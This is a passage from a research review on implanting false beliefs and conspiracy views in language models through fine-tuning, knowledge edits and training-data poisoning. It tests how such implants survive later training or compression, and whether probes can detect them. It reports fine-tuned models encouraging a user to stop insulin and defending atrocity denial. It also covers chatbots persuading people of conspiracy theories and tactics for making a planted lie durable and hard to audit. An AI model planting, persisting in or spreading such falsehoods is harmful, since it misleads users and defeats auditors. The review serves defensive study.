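The most direct evidence about conspiracy material is old. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-4 on such material made it less truthful, and that the effect spread somewhat to conspiracy theories the training had not covered. Outside research, an opponent of vaccines in Texas trained a public chatbot, Neo-LLM, on over 100,000 articles from a far-right conspiracy site, according to Futurism's *Anti-Vaxx Bots*.

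More recent studies train models on subjects related to conspiracy beliefs. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a closed model, on 100 questions about food safety with pseudoscientific answers. The fine-tuned model endorsed claims presented as challenges to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right. The researchers also scored how firmly it pushed back on messages from users with dangerous delusions, and the score fell from 0.74 to 0.10. When one user had stopped taking insulin because of "blocked chakras", the model encouraged the idea.

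On a 0-to-1 scale of how credulous or wellness-minded its answers were, the model's score rose by 0.86 on history and 0.87 on the weather. But the score also rose by 0.59 on questions meant as a neutral control, and the model lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so some of the change is probably a new writing style and general damage. Style alone still had an effect on another model, whose score for pushing back fell to 0.58 after it was trained on accurate food advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. Real conspiracy articles also have a strong style, so training on them could teach a habit of suspicion along with the claims.

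Which beliefs spread seems to depend on what kind of person would write the training text. Graham and colleagues trained another copy on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. It accepted racist pseudoscience when a question presented it in academic terms, but resisted conspiracy theories. This resistance was not dependable, since a model trained on right-leaning business advice wrote that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve".

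The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, the only open-weight model tested. Right-leaning economics answers moved it by an average of 0.04 on other subjects, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1. Left-leaning answers moved it by 0.09, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4.1.

The survey scores above 4.5 may well exaggerate what training would do, because a list of somebody's conspiracy beliefs is much closer to an assigned persona than to a set of training examples, and assigning a persona can move a model further than fine-tuning does. Putting five training examples in the prompt usually moved GPT-4.1 in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far on unrelated subjects. Graham and colleagues compared both kinds of prompt with a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to claim consciousness. On a measure of the traits that came with that claim, the fine-tuned model scored 31.5%, a prompt with examples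 27.4%, and a prompt that assigned the persona 82.3%.

Training on synthetic documents seems to shift a model's outlook less broadly than training on conversations. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, compares the two. After training on liberal or conservative conversations, the shift in a model's outlook weakened on questions further from the training subjects, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the model's attitude only on closely related questions, not on loosely related questions or practical tasks.

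This does not conflict with the case of the model that used a false law of gravity when estimating the chances of finding planets. That estimate depended on the law, whereas no fact about the Berlin Wall implies anything about vaccines. Documents asserting one conspiracy theory may therefore implant the theory without much of the conspiratorial outlook. Training the model on its own suspicious-sounding answers would probably spread the outlook better.

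Training a model on false claims can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers, then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. The share of its responses that were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, was 4% after training on slightly wrong mathematics and over 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics.

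Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed twelve recent news facts, one at a time. Some training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and others from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training. The coherent story caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts, and misalignment was generally greatest where the model still represented the true version as true. They suspect that asserting something it doesn't believe harms the model. If so, a conspiracy theory that denies well-known history would be an especially risky implant, since models resist believing it. However, they did not test synthetic documents, which might work differently.

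Misalignment can in turn lead to historical denial. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. In these models' internal representations, false statements that denied atrocities or praised the people responsible moved towards "true" more than any other kind tested. The Llama model defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged, far more often than when it was role-playing as Darwin. Training can therefore make a model more receptive to some conspiracy theories even when the training data contains none of them.

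### Conversations that changed people's minds

Whether a model can persuade people of a conspiracy theory matters more to the public than whether the model believes one. Costello and colleagues tested this persuasion in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. In the first three studies, a typical conversation took between five and six minutes.

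| Study and model | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o, fine-tuned to stop refusing | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The change of 13.6 points in the first study is 1.19 standard deviations, which is very large for a short conversation. The study excluded people with firm views, which makes the change look larger than it would in the general public. In that study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards.

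The fourth study also included GPT-5.2. When instructed to promote the theory, the model mostly argued against it, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

In the first study, people who heard arguments for one theory also came to believe more strongly in theories the conversation had not covered. This result was exploratory, but it is better evidence that accepting one theory makes others more believable, at least in people, than the survey correlations are.

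The accuracy instruction in the third study cut the persuasive effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds, but arguing against one worked about as well as before. About 15% of the time, the model did not argue for the theory, and in those cases it often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had. Only 6% of its checkable claims were clearly false, down from 23%, so it must have misled people largely by selecting and arranging true facts.

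People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the models argued against a theory, the proportion of participants who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

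The first study used a model whose weights had been altered only to stop it from refusing, and the other three relied on prompts, so none of these models had an implanted conspiracy theory. Either method may be enough for someone who wants a conspiratorial chatbot. Euronews (2026) reports that popular conservative accounts use a chatbot called "Uncensored AI" to spread outlandish claims. An implant becomes useful to a propagandist when other people will run the model with their own prompts.

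The experiments are still relevant to the harm an implant could do. Participants saw only the text, so the same arguments from an altered model should be about as convincing. The average effect would probably be smaller, because an altered model might just state the false claim when the subject came up, while these models were told to build the strongest case they could and keep pressing it.

However, an implant could defeat the best safeguard in the study, which was telling the model to use only accurate claims. That instruction relies on the model recognising false claims. A model trained on synthetic documents may treat the implanted claim as accurate, since such models usually kept asserting plausible falsehoods when challenged. Costello and colleagues did not test the instruction on a model with an implanted belief.

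Correction would also be harder. In the first study, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But the rebuttal came from a separate, standard copy of GPT-4o that was given the whole transcript and told to find the falsehoods. If someone asked an altered model to check its own claims, its answer would be based on the same false belief.

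## Experiments that keep training a model after the implant

Many people who download an open-weight model then fine-tune it on their own documents or conversations, or compress it to run on a smaller computer. Either step alters the weights and could damage an earlier implant. Knowledge edits often fade under further training, though unevenly. Researchers have hardly tested whether beliefs implanted by SDF fade too.

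### Fine-tuning an edited model

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or the older method MEND. They then fine-tuned the edited models on everyday reasoning questions unrelated to the edits.

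The experiments used several kinds of fine-tuning, including full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs much less memory, so many users choose it. The table gives success rates, in percent, for 1,000 edits when the model had to produce the new answer itself.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
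|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 78 | 44 | 81 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93 | 55 | 25 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51 | 47 | 10 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93 | 50 | 24 |

Averaged over these three models and all three numbers of edits, full fine-tuning cut the success rate by 38%, against 29 to 30% for LoRA and a close variant called DoRA. That is what one would expect, because full fine-tuning changes the edited matrices themselves and LoRA only adds something on top of them. (For the same reason, anyone who removes a LoRA correction gets the edit back intact.)

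But the results behind this average vary widely by model and editing method. Full fine-tuning removed almost none of the edits on GPT-J, fewer than LoRA did. On GPT-2 XL, it removed most of AlphaEdit's edits but left MEMIT's slightly stronger than before. So heavier training doesn't reliably remove edits, and the details of the training run may matter more than how many weights it adjusts.

The subject of the training data also affects how many edits survive. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned some models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and this usually removed more edits than training on the everyday reasoning questions did. With 100 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, the success rate fell to 76% after training on HotpotQA and to 90% after training on the reasoning questions.

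These rates are best treated as approximate. In one test on GPT-J, the overall success rate fell by 40 points, but by a separate count, only 25% of the edits that had worked stopped working. Those figures are hard to reconcile unless the two measures use different definitions of success.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits fade faster

AlphaEdit's scores generally fell more than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's score from 93% to 58%, but MEMIT's only from 86% to 76%. In larger batches, part of the gap arises because AlphaEdit started higher. With 10,000 edits, it fell from 84% to 46%, while MEMIT started at 49% and stayed there.

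Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite AlphaEdit's edits because AlphaEdit only uses directions that a layer's other stored facts don't use. If those directions hardly affect the model's ordinary output, overwriting them barely raises the training loss, so fine-tuning does little to preserve the edit.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a lack of training pressure to preserve an edit doesn't mean that training will change it. In simple gradient training, a matrix changes only along the directions of the inputs it receives, so if the fine-tuning texts never used AlphaEdit's directions, the edits in that matrix should be fairly safe. However, fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which changes the key that the subject's name produces, and the model can't retrieve the stored value if the key no longer matches. The study did not test these explanations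 against each other.

### Edited facts compared with ordinary knowledge

Models also forget some of what they learned in pretraining, so the decay of edits is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) chose 50 facts that a model already knew and edited each to be false, leaving 100 other known facts unedited for comparison. They removed any training text that shared significant words with the facts, so that the training could neither contradict the edits nor refresh the model's real knowledge.

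Researchers implanted false facts in Llama3-8B, then fine-tuned it on instructions paired with answers, a standard way to make a chatbot. The model still gave the false answer for 37% of the edits made with ROME and 63% of those made by fine-tuning a single layer. It still gave the right answer for 82 to 83% of the unedited facts.

A third method, MALMEN, trains a separate network to calculate the edits. Its edited facts and the untouched facts both scored 82% after fine-tuning, but the edits were still less durable. The edited facts fell from 100% during fine-tuning, whereas the untouched facts had already dropped from 100% to about 80% during editing and barely changed afterwards.

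On GPT-2 XL, the ranking of the methods depended on the data used for further training. ROME's edits ranked last after training on ordinary web text, film reviews or instructions, but first after training on short factual statements in the same format as the edits. Neither someone who implants a claim with ROME nor a user who later trains the model can therefore be sure whether the claim will survive, since neither knows what the other will do.

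The model's confidence in an edit did not reliably predict how long the edit would last. Edited models typically gave the false answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the right answer to an untouched question, yet the untouched facts lasted longer. Wen and Zhang suspect this is because a model learns ordinary facts from many differently worded texts and stores them across many layers, while an edit puts one phrasing into one place. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that editing changes activations much less than fine-tuning does, and that the edits that disappeared had changed them least.

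### When the false answer goes, the truth may not come back

Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL attribute Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple. Before the edit, the model's most likely answer was Microsoft, with a probability of 26%. The edit raised Apple's probability to 99%. They then trained the edited model on unrelated web text. After two passes through the text, Apple had dropped out of the top three answers, but Microsoft had not returned to them. The top three were now Intel (25%), Nokia (15%) and Google (8%).

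In the ROME experiments, the model rarely went back to the true answer. It more often named something else of the same kind, such as the wrong company or the wrong country. ROME had apparently erased the old fact fairly thoroughly. This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that the old answer survives elsewhere in an edited model, although they had to prompt the model with text about the original answer to bring it out.

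So an edited fact can meet three different ends:

- The false answer survives. Cheng and colleagues found that this happened most with common words, such as an edit that changed someone's religion to Islam.
- The true answer returns. One model had been edited to place the origin of the television series *Savdhaan India* in Poland, and went back to India after fine-tuning.
- The model gives neither. An edit moved the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model put him in London.

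A study that checks only whether the implanted falsehood survives would score London as a success, but London is no more useful than Philadelphia to a user who wants to know where Cars worked. The error may even be harder to investigate, because the wrong answer no longer matches what the editor intended.

Later training sometimes made a failed edit work. One model was edited to say that English was the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the French actress in Liu and colleagues' negation test. After the edit it answered "United States", and after unrelated fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in the same batch had been interfering with each other, and that the training removed some of the interference. The model may instead have fallen back on a common word, as their fine-tuned models often did when an edit failed. "English" is a very common answer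 to questions about languages.

### Training some layers and not others

If an edit is in particular layers, a user might try to protect or remove it by choosing which layers to train. The two studies have conflicting results on whether this works.

Wen and Zhang put edits into an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers after the 40th. The edits lasted as well as ordinary knowledge did. When they instead trained five layers at a time, the edits degraded most if those layers surrounded the edited one.

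Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, trained the model further, and checked how often the false answer remained more probable than the true one. It did so 91% of the time after training all the layers, 58% after training only the edited layers, and 60% after training only the other layers, which was meant to preserve the edits. The researchers suggest that training fewer layers forces bigger changes in each, which disrupts facts that depend on several layers working together.

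The experiments differ in the model, the editing method, the number of edits and how far the trained layers were from the edited ones, so both results could be right. However, using selective training to remove the edits lowers performance on the new task. Llama 2 scored 65% on the reasoning questions it was being trained for when only the edited layers were trained, against 81% when all layers were trained. The false answer also still ranked above the true one for most of the edits.

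### False text in the original training data

An implant can also enter much earlier, through the web pages a developer uses to train a model from scratch. The rest of training, including the stages that turn the model into a chatbot, then comes after the implant.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained versions of the open model OLMo, with between 600 million and 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In one experiment, 0.1% of the text consisted of invented conversations that favoured one side of a comparison. Half of the 100 comparisons were false factual claims, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and half were product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones. The researchers then gave the models standard chat training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

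The bias survived further training. On questions worded differently from the training data, poisoned models of every size preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did. One finished chatbot said that Texas was slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both states to support the claim.

The chat training taught the models to be helpful and harmless and didn't discuss these comparisons, so there was no particular reason for it to change what they had learned about the height of Mont Blanc. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a hidden phrase meant to unlock harmful answers. They found no consistent sign that the phrase still worked after safety training, which dealt directly with harmful requests. Later training may therefore remove an implant mostly when it covers the same subject. These small models had seen about 5% of OLMo's usual training text,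 so the result might differ at full scale.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of a study in *Nature Medicine*, reports that even a small amount of false medical text in a training dataset can produce harmful models. AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning*, a company blog post and weak evidence on its own, lists supervised fine-tuning among the measures that are not enough to stop misinformation from deliberately corrupted models.

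### Could true documents undo a belief implanted by SDF?

The obvious remedy for training on false documents is training on true ones. The closest thing to a controlled test of this remedy mixes the two. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models of up to seven billion parameters on texts about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of texts that gave a false answer (the tiger). With 10% false texts, the models gave false answers 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

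True documents clearly help when they are mixed with the false ones during training. Unrelated text may also have an effect, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing unrelated web text into SDF training affects how strongly a model believes the claim. But a user who downloads an altered model cannot change the mixture it was trained on.

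Two other results from Churina and colleagues suggest that removing a false belief afterwards could be harder. The models' preferences tended to stay the same for long periods of training and then change suddenly, so brief training on true documents might seem to have no effect. Copying activations from a clean model into a poisoned one restored the correct preference in at most 57% of cases, and it helped less where the false preference was stronger.

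The literature lacks a straightforward experiment that implants a belief with SDF, trains the model on ordinary conversations or true documents, and then repeats the tests of belief depth. Le-Cascarino's student project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, does part of this by implanting beliefs and then trying to reverse them, but it had only 34 eligible questions. Jose and Stastny also trained SDF models further, but they did so to test whether the implanted belief affected what the models learned next.

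SDF presents a claim in thousands of differently worded documents and usually adjusts many layers, which is closer to how models acquire ordinary knowledge than a ROME edit is. If Wen and Zhang are right about why ordinary knowledge lasts, one can guess that SDF beliefs will outlast edits when the later training is about something else. Training on true documents about the same subject might displace them more easily, because SDF works best on claims that the model already finds fairly probable, and true claims often are. This would help least with events after the knowledge cutoff, where the model may have found the false version more probable to begin with.

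### Compressing the model

Models normally store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to fit into fewer bits, commonly four, which lets people run large models on ordinary machines. The rounding could in principle erase a small edit.

Compressing a model after editing it mostly leaves the edits in place. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) made batches of 50 edits to Llama-3 8B, then compressed the model with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Their results imply that edits still earned at least 92% of the maximum score after AWQ compression to four bits. GPTQ did more damage, leaving about 84% for MEMIT edits and 58% for LoRA edits. The steepest losses came between four bits and two. Deleting the less important weights, another way to shrink a model, also weakened edits, and the effect grew as more weights were deleted.

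Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that the model scored about the same on a test of general knowledge whichever method they used, so the score did not show whether the edits had survived. They did not test SDF beliefs. Their LoRA edits are the closest to SDF in technique, but each taught the model one answer to one question, without any supporting story.

### Why a user can't rely on decay

Suppose a company downloads a model that someone has edited to say that vaccines contain microchips, and fine-tunes it to answer questions about insurance. The company tests the model only on insurance, so it doesn't find out whether the edit survived. A retention rate of 37% describes a large group of edits, and the company can't tell from it whether this particular edit is still there.

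The averages also come from edits that nobody had tried to make durable. Someone spreading a lie can fine-tune a few copies of the altered model on popular datasets, compress them, and publish the version in which the lie survives best. They can also choose a falsehood whose key word is common, or use SDF. They need only one claim to survive, while researchers often measure decay across thousands of edits that may interfere with each other.

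Further training can remove a correction to a dangerous medical error as readily as it removes a lie, and the user would be unaware either way. To find out, they would have to ask the model about the edited fact before and after training, which requires already knowing which fact was edited.

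## Reading the implant inside the model with probes

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its answers, but a model can give the same answer whether or not it believes the claim. Anyone who has the weights can also record the activations behind an answer. A truth probe, a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones, uses those activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. If a model keeps answering 450°F but its activations resemble those it produces for falsehoods, it may be complying without believing the claim.

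### Training a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The model processes each one, and software records the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, where attention has gathered information from the whole statement. Training then finds the vector w that best predicts the labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this logistic formula:

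p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

- h is the activation for one statement, and μ is the average activation over all the training statements.
- The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.
- σ turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, μ is (2, 2), and training gave w = (2, −0.5). In an unaltered model, "Cakes bake at 350°F" might produce the activation (3, 3). Subtracting μ leaves (1, 1), the sum is 1.5, and p is 0.82. "Cakes bake at 450°F" might produce (1, 1), which gives a sum of −1.5 and a p of 0.18.

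Suppose someone implants the cake claim and, for simplicity, w and μ stay the same. If the 450°F statement now produces (3.5, 2), its p rises to 0.95. If the 350°F statement produces (1, 2), its p falls to 0.12. The probe wasn't trained on statements about cakes, so this result only means that the 450°F statement now resembles the true statements in the training set.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models represent truth in this way because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that tracks which kind of text it is processing can therefore predict the rest better. They built a one-layer model that developed such a signal from text with this pattern. It memorised individual facts quickly and learned to separate true from false much later. If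 the signal in large models has the same origin, then SDF, which places the false claim in thousands of documents that otherwise look accurate, seems well suited to changing it.

### What else a probe can pick up

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training statements, which may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only to tell likely text from unlikely text. These probes did well on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but worse than chance on some sets where the true statements are less probable than the false ones. For example, LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

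Probes generalize better when their training set includes statements with opposite meanings. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one number is smaller than another. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

But an accurate probe may rely on a direction that the model hardly uses. Marks and Tegmark found that logistic probes and vectors made by subtracting averages classified statements about equally well. On the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the vectors scored 0.85 and 0.97 at changing the model's verdicts, as described earlier, while logistic probes trained on the same statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52. The gap was smaller on the 70-billion-parameter model.

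Probes can misclassify negated statements, which matters here because many conspiracy theories deny that something happened. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about where cities are, at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified statements of the same kind almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they labelled almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. An auditor who chose one of those layers could conclude that an unaltered model represents "The Berlin Wall did not exist" as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

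Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that took several steps of counting or arithmetic to judge. Asking the model whether each statement was correct changed the direction that the probes found. How a probe classifies a disputed claim therefore depends partly on which statements it was trained on and how the model was prompted.

### Do implanted claims look true to a standard probe?

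In the first of their two probe tests, Slocum and colleagues trained logistic probes on activations from layer 35 of their altered Llama 3.3 70B models. The 200 training examples came from a database of real things such as companies, artists and plants. Each example described one item, such as a Colombian airline, offered two categories for it, and gave either the right or the wrong one as the answer. They checked that the probes also worked on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

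They then used 40 two-option questions about each implanted claim, showing the model each question once with the true answer and once with the false one. They counted the implant as successful on a question only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

SDF and prompting both scored high on most claims and lowest on the most egregious ones. In the altered models, the probe classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false, so the models did not simply hold the false version alongside the real one.

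Prompting did surprisingly well, given that the prompted models gave up their claims when challenged. The reason may be a distinction that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes between statements that are correct according to the model's own knowledge and statements that agree with text in the prompt. A model that faithfully follows a false text is still correct in the second sense. A probe trained on ordinary facts can't tell the two apart, because its training set has no prompts that contradict the facts.

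*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related failure. A probe trained only on examples from a model that is complying with instructions may learn to detect the prescribed answer instead of the truth. It can then fail even though a different linear probe could still recover the truth from the same activations.

One follow-up test by Slocum and colleagues fits this explanation. When they added a system prompt saying that the model had been trained on something false, the probe's readings changed more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. In a blog post about the work, they write that a high error rate on standard probes would suggest that a model genuinely believes the implanted facts. The results from the prompted models show that a high error rate isn't enough evidence of belief on its own.

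The probes' results favored the implants less strongly when the researchers replaced the two-option questions with ordinary exchanges between a user and a chatbot. In this format, the probes also often classed the false version as true in the unaltered model, so they probably didn't work well on such exchanges.

### Training a probe to find the implants

A standard probe might miss a difference between implants and real knowledge because nobody trained it to look for one. In their second test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to find this difference, a method they call adversarial probing. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with 40,000 documents for each. They also collected 20 other facts that they had not trained the model on.

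Each probe was trained on layer 15 activations from labelled statements about 59 of the 60 facts, then tested on the one left out. To do well, the probe needed a single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from all the true statements.

The probes identified most of the false implants, but they failed on all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. The researchers describe these claims as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning that they found no direction in the activations that separated the two.

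The true implants controlled for the possibility that a probe might pass the test just by recognising facts the model had recently learned from machine-written text. Such a probe would wrongly class the true implants as false, since they came from the same process. The 20 untouched facts made sure that the probe also recognised ordinary knowledge.

To see how much the shortcut helped, the researchers then removed the true implants from the probes' training data. The new probes caught more of the before-cutoff claims, but two of those and all the after-cutoff claims still often passed as true. SDF evidently leaves a trace related to machine-written text rather than to truth, but that trace wasn't enough for the probes to reliably catch the most plausible claims.

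Other probes might detect claims that these probes miss. These were trained on only 59 facts, so training may have missed a direction that exists, and a more complex classifier could use patterns that no single direction captures. The result for after-cutoff claims is the least surprising, since unaltered models often preferred the false versions of those claims.

### Does a detectable difference mean disbelief?

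Slocum and colleagues caution against assuming that the model still represents a claim as false just because a probe succeeded, and they looked for the features a probe was using. They trained a probe on all 60 facts by subtracting averages, then compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Soo and colleagues used to build steering vectors. They examined by hand the 20 features that matched the probe most strongly, in the same or the opposite direction.

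Some of these features do suggest disbelief. One responds to false geography, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada. Another responds to conspiracy theories, including the claims that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and that nuclear bombs don't exist. Both were associated with the false implants. The researchers point out that the Berlin Wall hoax already resembles a conspiracy theory, and that training on thousands of documents about it makes it look like a widely discussed one.

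Another feature associated with the false implants responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as pitching a baseball at 90% of the speed of light or lifting an elephant with a helium balloon. This could mean that the model stores an implant somewhat like a thought experiment, which would be closer to pretending than to believing. The association may also arise just because several of the implants are about strange physics.

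A few features that the probe associated with truth respond to what the researchers call "normalness": data that fits the usual pattern, or cautious and traditional choices. So the probe may have identified the implants partly by the surprised tone of their training documents, which also led models to name an implant when asked about surprising beliefs. Surprise has little to do with disbelief, since many real facts are surprising. The true implants should have controlled for this, but only partly if their documents expressed less surprise than those for the false implants.

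Because a single probe covered every class of claim, the analysis can't show which features identified any particular claim as implanted. The probe may have detected the egregious claims through features linked to falsehood and the subtle ones through "normalness".

Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could notice even traces that have nothing to do with truth, and infer that the associated claims may be false. A model might then believe an implanted claim at first and later doubt it without anyone correcting it.

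### Counting words for "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger examined implants with a method that needs no labelled statements. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates an activation from a middle layer into the words that it makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. It relies on one matrix per layer:

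J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is the activation after the last layer. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in h_final changes when each number in h changes slightly. Averaging over many texts and token positions removes the effects of any particular context. To interpret a new activation, the software multiplies it by J and then applies the model's final table of weights, which scores every token. The top-scoring tokens describe the activation.

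Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The lens produces words in both languages for Qwen3-8B. They reasoned that a model repeating something it represents as false would tend to have such words in its activations, even if it never wrote them.

The table shows the average count for layers 16 to 28, just after the model processes a fact in the prompt. The prompt-conditioned model was trained on tagged documents to accept any fact in its prompt.

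| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another model's training | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned | True | 0.010 |

The original model showed clear signs of rejecting a false fact placed in its prompt. An SDF model showed almost none for its own implant, and the prompt-conditioned model showed almost none for facts it had never been trained on. Counts taken while the models wrote their answers followed the same pattern.

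The result for the original model seems to contradict the results from the standard probes, which classed most prompted claims as true. But the experiments used different models and prompts. Slocum and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 20 prompts for each claim, while Sutradhar and Roger supplied a single sentence in a tag. The two methods also measure different things, since a model can represent an answer as correct for the conversation it appears in and still be primed to output the word "wrong".

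A low count could also mean that fine-tuning changed how the model represents falsehood, so that a lens built for the original model no longer worked. Sutradhar and Roger built a new lens for each trained model and got essentially the same results.

The other explanation is that training simply made the models less likely to flag anything as false, and some evidence supports this. The researchers put Marks and Tegmark's false statements in the system prompt without the special tag, so the trained models had no particular reason to accept them. The original model's count was 1.74, while the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. With the tag, the original model's count was 1.46 and the trained models' counts were 0 to 0.01. The tag clearly has its own effect, but part of the drop comes from a general loss of scepticism. This fits the earlier finding that SDF models more readily accept invented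 rivers and minerals as real.

Across 80 facts, the lens's falsity counts also had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the prompt-conditioned model kept a claim after two challenges. After the extra stage of reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model was somewhat less likely to keep claims with more signs of falsity.

### When training targets the measure itself

The reward in that extra stage was nearly the same as the main behavioural score. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against one of their measures of belief makes the evaluations harder to trust. This was one reason they used the lens, which played no part in the reward.

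The lens isn't fully independent of that training, though, because it measures what a model is disposed to say, which training on its statements can change directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its middle layers even when nobody interrupted it. Training a model never to call a claim false might similarly remove the word "false" from its middle layers, whatever the model believes.

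Sutradhar and Roger's 15 English terms also leave out "fictional" and "pretend", so a model that treated the tagged fact as part of a story could get a low score without believing the fact. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when a Claude model played a different character, the lens showed it flagging its own responses as fictional.

### Could an auditor use a probe?

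An auditor who downloads an open-weight model can record its activations, but a probe only classifies the statements that the auditor gives it. The auditor would need to suspect that the model has a false belief about vaccines and microchips before testing for one. The Jacobian lens also requires the claim to appear in text that the model reads or writes.

If the auditor already suspects the claim and knows that it is false, asking the model is easier than using a probe. A probe adds information when the model's answer disagrees with its internal representation, as might happen if the model is playing a role or behaving well only for the audit. After a successful SDF implant the two agree, because the training has changed what the model represents as true, so standard probes are least useful against the deepest implants.

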